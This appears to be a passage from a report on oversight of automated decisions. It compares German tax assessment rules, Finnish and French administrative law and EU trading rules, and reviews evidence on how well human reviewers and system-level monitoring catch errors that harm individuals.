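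Knight bore most of the damage itself. Its trades moved the price of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices and others better ones. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in the agency's first case under the market access rule. A trading firm that supervises its software badly can lose its own money within minutes, which gives it a reason to supervise it well. The lender has less reason to do so, because a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant.

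### German tax assessments

A tax assessment is a decision about a person, and in Germany software can make it alone. Since 1 January 2017, section 155(4) of the German Fiscal Code has allowed tax offices to issue assessments exclusively by automated means ("ausschließlich automationsgestützt" in the German text reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe) if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Under the Code, the decision is complete when the automated processing ends. The GDPR permits this under its exception for decisions authorised by law, provided the law protects the taxpayer.

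The main difficulty was an older principle of German law, which requires tax authorities to investigate the facts of each case on their own initiative, including facts that favour the taxpayer (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, 2026). It is hard to see how a tax office can meet this duty if no official reads the return.

The government argued that the old system was the greater danger. According to its bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 18/7457*, the tax administration might soon be unable to work as the constitution requires unless parliament changed the rules. Officials with too many returns would presumably check some carefully and approve others with little scrutiny, and people with the same income might then pay different amounts of tax.

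Critics saw the reform itself as a threat to the rule of law. In *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung durch den Finanzausschuss des Deutschen Bundestages*, a statement for an association concerned with the tax courts, Brandt (2016) objected that the bill restricted the duty to investigate by tying the extent of an investigation to general experience, cost-effectiveness and expediency. The Code now allows authorities to take these factors into account.

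The legislature's answer was a risk management system, which is software that decides which returns an official should examine. The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* describes it as the means of upholding the duty to investigate. Section 88(5) of the Code sets four minimum conditions:

- The system must select enough cases at random for officials to review comprehensively.
- Officials must review the cases that the system flags.
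- Officials must be able to pick out other cases themselves.
- The authorities must regularly review whether the system is achieving its aims.

Suppose a nurse declares the salary her employer has reported and the same commuting costs as last year. The system finds nothing unusual, and she receives her assessment without any official seeing the return. The next year she claims a home office for the first time, so the system flags that item for an official to check.

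She can also ask for an official to handle her case before the decision. Tax returns that may lead to an automated assessment must include a field where taxpayers can explain why a person should handle their case. If the nurse writes that she isn't sure whether a payment from her employer is taxable, the office must not process the return by machine alone. This is better timed than human intervention on request under the GDPR, but she has to know that the field matters and realise that her case is unusual. If she disagrees with the assessment, she can file an objection, and the tax office must then examine the whole case again.

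Automation can also deprive taxpayers of a hearing. An authority should normally hear them before it departs significantly from their return to their disadvantage, but the Code lets it skip the hearing for automated decisions if the circumstances don't call for one.

### What happened to the random checks

The random cases are essential to this arrangement because they can reveal risks that the software does not look for and so would not flag. The state of Rhineland-Palatinate issues more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so a random share of 2% is about 26,000 cases. If the software overlooked an error in one return in a thousand, that sample would contain about 26 examples, which is probably enough to reveal a pattern if officials check the cases properly.

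In *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), the audit court of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate examined 488 randomly selected income tax assessments and found defects in how officials had processed 293 of them (60%). Officials had checked these cases no more thoroughly than those in which they only had to deal with particular warnings. They had taken steps to establish the facts in only one case in five, and had sometimes accepted a doubtful commuting distance without looking it up.

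The auditors also counted a case as defective when an official should have asked more questions, so not every defect meant a wrong tax bill. The errors they could measure left more than €184,000 in tax unpaid and led taxpayers to overpay by almost €9,000. The state tax office replied that officials had processed most of these cases before it trained them to handle random checks, and that results were already improving. But auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had made similar findings, so the problem was probably not confined to one state.

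The consequences went beyond the 488 files because federal and state working groups used data from the random cases to decide how to adjust the software across Germany. If officials miss errors in the sample, the system will wrongly appear to work well in its regular review. The state then fails two of the four legal conditions at once, although it would appear to meet both on a checklist. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz recommended more precise instructions and a second signature from a supervisor. It also wanted to make clear that finding a taxpayer's claim "credible and plausible" was not enough in a random check. The state had meanwhile cut the share of cases chosen at random from 3% to 2%, in line with the rest of the country.

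### Finland's rules for routine decisions

Finland has gone further than Germany by adopting a general law for automated decisions across its public administration. Its authorities had automated decisions for years, assuming that existing law was neutral about technology. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks whether bills comply with the constitution, challenged that assumption in 2018 and 2019, when the government proposed automating immigration decisions.

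The main objection was about accountability. Under section 118 of the Finnish Constitution, officials are personally responsible for the lawfulness of their actions, and anyone whose rights they violate can seek their punishment as well as compensation. If software refuses an application, it isn't clear which official has acted. The constitution also requires any exercise of public power to have a basis in law, and legislation to guarantee good administration, including the right to a hearing, reasons and an appeal. A general statute on administrative procedure, written for human officials, did not clearly provide a legal basis for decisions by software. In 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax administration's automated decisions on similar grounds.

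The Finnish government proposed new legislation in September 2022, and the committee gave its opinion on 20 January 2023, according to a presentation on the bill (Hirvonen, 2023). Parliament approved it on 23 February, according to the pension insurer Varma, and it took effect on 1 May 2023. Systems already in use had 18 more months to comply. The legislation added a chapter to the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers state and municipal authorities and the regions that run health and social services (Finlex, 2003).

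An authority may automate a decision only if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that do. The transport and communications agency Traficom says that an official decides any matter that needs further investigation, and that it doesn't use learning AI for automated decisions. Hirvonen likewise describes the law as limited to "rule-based" automation, in which people write the rules that the software applies. Some of these systems may therefore be too simple to fall under the AI Act.

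Suppose an agency issues a permit to anyone who is over 18, has paid the fee and has no unpaid fines. Software can check all three conditions. If the permit also requires the applicant to be "suitable", someone has to weigh the evidence, so an official must decide at least that part.

The difficult step is deciding in advance which matters are routine. For example, an applicant may have an unpaid fine only because the agency sent it to the wrong address, and the software will treat that applicant like any other debtor unless someone foresaw the problem. The Finnish test depends on officials' ability to anticipate such cases and on a way to correct the ones they miss.

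The rules on accountability answer the constitutional objection fairly directly. Before an authority uses an automated process, it must document the process, test it and make a formal decision to deploy it, which identifies who is responsible. If the software later applies an unlawful rule, anyone harmed can trace the rule to the officials who approved it.

The applicant must also generally be able to request a free administrative review, which the authority can't leave to the software. This right matters less when the authority has granted the application in full.

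Finnish authorities also use software to support officials, which the law treats differently from automated decision-making. At the registration office PRH, a system may prepare a draft decision, which the responsible officer verifies and finalises. The office does not regard this as automated decision-making under the Act, and that is right if the officer examines the draft. If the officer signs every draft unread, the case is much like that of Uber's reviewers in Kraków.

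Since July 2018, Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an official, several officials together or an automated process to make a decision. The provision gives automated decisions a legal basis but does not itself set any of the Finnish conditions.

### The French requirement to master the algorithm

The French Constitutional Council, which can review a law before it takes effect, considered similar objections in June 2018. A new data protection law allowed public authorities to make individual decisions based solely on an algorithm. Members of parliament who challenged it argued that authorities would give up their power to assess each person's situation. They also argued that if an algorithm changed its own rules through learning, authorities would no longer know which rules they had applied.

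In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the provision. It reasoned that the algorithm only applies rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance, and that the law doesn't let an authority depart from existing law or decide without a legal basis. It also relied on three conditions:

- The decision must state that the authority used an algorithm, and the person can ask how it works in broad terms. If the authority can't explain this without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision on the algorithm alone.
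- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely solely on the algorithm when it decides the appeal. A court can then review the decision and demand information about the algorithm.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion.

The last condition excludes many welfare decisions. An authority could automate a grant that depends on income and family size, but not a disability allowance that depends on a diagnosis.

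The Council added that the authority must master the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to a person, intelligibly and in detail, how the algorithm handled their case. It therefore concluded that an authority may not base decisions solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

This requires system-level oversight, but its purpose is to help the individual. An official who knows that the software is 99% accurate but can't tell a family why it lost its grant has not mastered the software in the Council's sense. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for passenger screening four years later. It left unclear whether an authority may use a model that no longer changes but that nobody can explain, though such a model would fail the French test.

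The French rule on secrets is stricter than the case-by-case weighing in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In France, an authority that wants to keep an algorithm's workings secret must have a person make the decision. Germany keeps the details of its tax risk software secret if publishing them could help people evade tax. The two positions may be compatible, because the German secret concerns which returns an official checks. The tax follows from published law, so the nurse can recalculate her bill without knowing why the software didn't flag her return.

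### What the accepted systems have in common

The four regimes differ in detail, but most have a legal basis, cover simple or reversible decisions, assign responsibility clearly and provide a way to reach a human.

| | Trading in the EU | German tax | Finnish administration | French administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | MiFID II and its regulation | Fiscal Code | Administrative Procedure Act | Data protection law |
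| What software may decide alone | Orders within preset limits | Assessments that give no reason for an official to step in | Matters that need no case-by-case consideration | Decisions with no sensitive data and an explainable algorithm |
| Who answers for it | The person who authorised the software, the trader in charge and senior management | The tax authorities | Officials identified when the authority deploys the system | The authority, which must master the algorithm |
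| Human route for the person affected | Usually not needed | A field in the return, then an objection | Administrative review | Appeal, then a court |

A legal basis makes automation lawful, and creating one requires a legislature to debate the conditions publicly. In Finland and France, a constitutional body also had the chance to object before the rules took effect. An organisation that decides for itself that a dashboard provides enough oversight faces neither check.

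Trading fits the pattern least well. A firm generally can't reverse a completed trade, and the orders are often complex. The regulation compensates with hard limits on how much the software can do before a person has to step in. That works because the main risk is the total amount of money at stake, which a firm can cap. Capping the number of refusals wouldn't help the lender determine whether any particular refusal was wrong.

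Tax assessments are easier to reverse. If the nurse pays €300 too much and notices in time, the tax office can refund it. But if an authority wrongly withholds €300 from someone who needs it for rent, paying it three months later won't undo an eviction. Whether a decision is reversible therefore depends on the person's circumstances as well as the type of decision, and none of these laws fully deals with that.

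Responsibility is clearest in trading and in Finland, where specific people approve the system. The German provisions assign responsibility to the tax authorities as institutions. This may partly explain why the random checks were so weak, since the auditors found no precise instructions on how thorough a check should be and wanted supervisors to take part.

The lender could meet some of these conditions now by naming the person who approves each new version of its scoring model, blocking the system automatically when refusals rise sharply, and sending random files to officers for a full review. But no statute authorises its refusals the way the Fiscal Code authorises a tax assessment, and a score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan is not a routine matter in the Finnish sense. Even a simple rule would not have helped the applicant whose income was missing a digit, because software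 that applied the rule correctly would still have used the wrong income and refused her.

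## Does system-level oversight find the errors that harm individuals?

System-level oversight can find errors that affect many people in the same way, but it often misses errors that affect one person or a small group, because these errors barely change the totals. Case-by-case review isn't a dependable alternative, since people who check a machine's decisions often miss its mistakes and sometimes add their own.

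This evidence matters because the law requires more than a person's presence. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and the test in data protection law is whether a person's involvement in a decision was meaningful. The evidence could soon matter more, because Laux and Ruschemeier propose in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the harmonised standards refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI.

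### How well people check individual decisions

The best-known critique is Green's (2021) *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result, so the critique concerns case-by-case review, not monitoring.

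Green concludes that most research contradicts these policies' assumption that people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Police officers in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk assessment software, but typically to detain people it recommends releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. One exception is Allegheny County, where child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

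*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares a judge's decisions with and without recommendations from one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment. The recommendations did not significantly improve the decisions, and the judge's overrides were not necessarily correct. The evidence comes from one judge, but it is consistent with Green's wider survey.

Explanations don't reliably help people catch a system's errors. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software gave a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly worse treatments. A credit officer who reads "refused because of low income" may likewise find the reason convincing and not check whether the income figure is correct.

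Working conditions can also make it hard for reviewers to correct decisions they know are wrong. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but according to the EDPS, they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes.

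Regulators sometimes treat frequent disagreement with the software as a sign of meaningful review. The EDPS is concerned about human review of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, because police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is as ambiguous as the one for the lender's credit officers. Green adds that more disagreement wouldn't necessarily help, because people often overrule the software in the wrong cases. If an agency trusts an algorithm only when staff regularly overrule it, Green thinks the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

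### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could keep or return money lent to them. The researchers used the results to train software to predict how an applicant would perform as an employee or borrower.

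That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen had performed well. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- 460 decided without software.
- 474 received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 received advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

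The researchers told the participants which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one. They followed neither closely, choosing an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the software rated that applicant two grades above the other. The advice still changed the results. Without software, the professionals favoured women. With the fair system they no longer did, and with the generic one they discriminated against women. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair system did not remove bias over nationality.

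Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. That offers little reassurance to anyone who relies on reviewers, because the professionals rejected a lot of advice but were no better at rejecting the discriminatory advice. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

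The professionals in the experiment took part online and chose between simplified profiles, with no real job or loan at stake, although EDPS describes it as a field experiment. A credit officer with the applicant's documents and a legal duty to consider them might do better.

The people producing the bias could also hardly have noticed it, because someone who picks seven men and five women from 12 pairs has no reason to suspect anything. The researchers could detect the pattern because they had more than 5,700 choices from the group with the generic system and could compare them with the other groups. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of the study, calls for continuous monitoring of outcomes, which this finding supports. But the experiment did not test such monitoring, and the failure of individual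 reviewers doesn't prove that a monitoring team in a real bank would succeed.

### An alarm that stays silent

Suppose the lender's system wrongly refuses 2% of its 50,000 daily applicants, or 1,000 people, and an alarm goes off if the rate reaches 2.5%. A software update then makes the system ignore parental benefit when it calculates income. The system now wrongly refuses 40% of the 250 daily applicants (0.5% of the total) who receive this benefit.

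| Each day | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals, all 50,000 applicants | 1,000 (2%) | 1,095 (2.19%) |
| Wrongful refusals, the 250 on parental benefit | 5 (2%) | 100 (40%) |
| All refusals, all 50,000 applicants | 10,000 (20%) | 10,095 (20.19%) |
| All refusals, the 250 on parental benefit | 50 (20%) | 145 (58%) |

The alarm stays silent because the overall rate has risen by only 0.19 percentage points. It would stay silent even if the system wrongly refused all 250, since the total would then be 1,245 errors, or 2.49%. At a 40% error rate, the group would have to make up about 1.3% of applicants to set off the alarm.

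The lender could catch this fault by setting the alarm at 2.1%, but chance alone would then cause about 20 false alarms a year, and staff who investigate that many may take the next alarm less seriously.

The example also understates the lender's difficulty, because it assumes that someone can count wrongful refusals. A lender learns about wrongful approvals when borrowers stop paying, but a person it has refused never gets the chance to show that they would have repaid. The lender can easily count total refusals, but that number varies by about 90 a day through chance alone, so an increase of 95 would not stand out.

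### What would reveal the fault

The simplest solution is to break the results down by group. A chart of applicants on parental benefit would show their refusal rate rising from 20% to 58%, too large a jump to mistake for chance.

But the lender has to choose the right group before it knows where the fault is. Suppose it breaks results down only by age and sex, and all the applicants on parental benefit are among the 7,500 women aged 25 to 40 who apply each day. The refusal rate for that whole group would rise only from 20% to 21.3%. The lender may also lack the necessary data. It probably knows who receives parental benefit, but it is less likely to know applicants' ethnic origin, and the law restricts the use of such data even for detecting bias.

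Complaints can reveal groups that the lender never thought to define. The EDPS recommends feedback forms, clear appeal procedures and anonymous reporting, because the people affected notice problems that developers and auditors often can't see. If 5% of refused applicants complain, the lender receives about seven complaints a day from people on parental benefit, compared with two or three before the update. Those seven arrive among roughly 500 others, so staff will notice the pattern only if they record what each complaint is about. If they do, they will have about 50 complaints about the same benefit after a week, which should be hard to overlook.

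This makes the lender's oversight depend on the people it has harmed, which is also Green's objection to human intervention on request.

Breaking down the results would not have helped the applicant whose income was missing a digit if hers was the only file affected. The lender could still catch the error by automatically comparing each applicant's declared income with their bank statements and sending mismatches to a credit officer. This is a system-wide check that finds errors in individual files.

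### What monitoring sees and a reviewer doesn't

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out a framework that combines both kinds of oversight. They developed it from a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a trained overseer with a stop button counts as effective only if fewer or less serious errors reach people.

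The framework has three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a person can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm. In the systemic layer, people study the system's behaviour over many cases, then retrain it, redesign it or change how the organisation uses it. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties. Most system-level oversight belongs to the systemic layer.

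Gaube and colleagues illustrate the layers with software that transcribes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, particularly for people whose first language isn't English, which can lower their ratings. A hiring manager who reads one garbled transcript may blame the applicant's microphone, but a technician who compares ratings across groups can see that applicants with a foreign accent regularly score lower.

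The technician's chart also can't show which applicants deserved a better score, but the hiring manager can listen to the recording and judge the answer. Gaube and colleagues therefore want the layers to exchange information. If a credit officer at the lender notices two refusals in which the software ignored parental benefit, the officer should report them to the technical team, because correcting only those two files would leave the other 98 wrongful refusals that day in place.

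The framework also helps to explain why the alarm failed. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for signals and ask whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The lender's analyst lacks the right information because the screen combines the 250 people on parental benefit with everyone else, so better training would not help. Even with the right chart, the analyst might miss the change, since people are bad at staying alert during long periods of passive watching, and moving them from individual files to a dashboard doesn't fix that.

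Gaube and colleagues tried their documentation template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they used it to identify that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This suggests the template is useful for planning, but they did not measure whether organisations that use it catch more errors. They also acknowledge that it is hard to test whether oversight meets legal requirements.

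### When the overseers can't or won't act

Two of EDPS's examples show that oversight can fail even when the problem affects a large share of the people concerned. In one, the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm in 2020 to adjust grades according to each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered most. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

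The algorithm's national results can also hide harm to individuals. If they look much like those of earlier years, a person who checks only those results has little reason to worry, even though a brilliant student at a school with a poor record may have lost a university place.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could override them, but many processed them without proper review because management set volume targets. A dashboard that counted notices sent would have made the scheme look successful. The lender could make the same mistake by rewarding its monitoring team for keeping the system running, which would give the team a reason not to stop it.

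The EDPS uses these cases to challenge common assumptions about oversight, for example that operators have the authority to intervene or that a person can compensate for a defective system. It doesn't offer a legal interpretation. It chose the cases to illustrate how oversight fails, so they don't show how often it fails.

### Green's institutional oversight

Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, showing that it suits the decision and is trustworthy enough for the stakes. If people are supposed to oversee the algorithm, the agency would need evidence that they can, from experiments first with laypeople and then with the staff who would do the work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models this step on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval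 before they use surveillance technology.

Green is sceptical of human review but would allow system-level oversight where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. In those cases, the algorithm would decide mostly or entirely by itself while people supervised it, because too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. Finland similarly restricts automation to routine matters.

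This approach could have stopped some bad systems early. An agency that had to publish evidence before launching something like Robodebt would have found it harder to assume that staff would catch the errors. The approach would do less about the lender's parental benefit fault, which a later update introduced into a system that might have passed every earlier test. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring systems after launch, particularly how staff override the algorithm and whether those overrides differ by race, but override records don't show errors in files that nobody opened.

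Green's proposal is also meant for governments. A private lender has no electorate to approve its scoring model, although a regulator could demand the same evidence.

### Humanwashing and the shortage of field studies

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" often serves to make a system sound safe. They compare this to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They test for humanwashing by asking what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for it, and they suspect it if nobody can point to an effect.

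Part of their evidence is a review of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people and AI together performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them led to losses in decision tasks. Results improved where the AI was no better than people but got worse where the AI was better, so adding a reviewer to a very accurate system may lower its overall accuracy. But these are averages, and a reviewer who makes a few more mistakes overall might still be the only one to notice a missing digit.

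*Humanwashing* is a short conceptual paper and doesn't measure how often companies make empty claims, but its test is useful and applies equally to system-level oversight. If the lender advertises that "experts monitor our system around the clock", an applicant learns nothing about what the experts look at or whether they have ever found a wrongful refusal. A better claim would be that the team found 240 of 300 known errors last month and corrected them before the letters went out.

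Very few organisations seem to publish such figures, and field research is scarce. *Crediting humans*, a study of consumer lending from a project at the Berlin research institute HIIG, notes a lack of empirical research on the real-world conditions that affect decisions made jointly by people and machines. Wilson and colleagues also say that surveys and observation of people at work still need to be done.

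The best field evidence on checks of a whole system may therefore come from auditors, such as those who found defects in 60% of Rhineland-Palatinate's random tax checks. Passenger screening figures show how many matches reviewers discard, but not how many dangerous passengers the software misses. None of the studies by Green, Gaudeul, Gaube, Wilson and their colleagues measures what share of wrongful decisions a monitoring team finds in daily operation. A lender could start to fill this gap by recording whether it learned of each wrongful refusal from a chart, a credit officer or the applicant.
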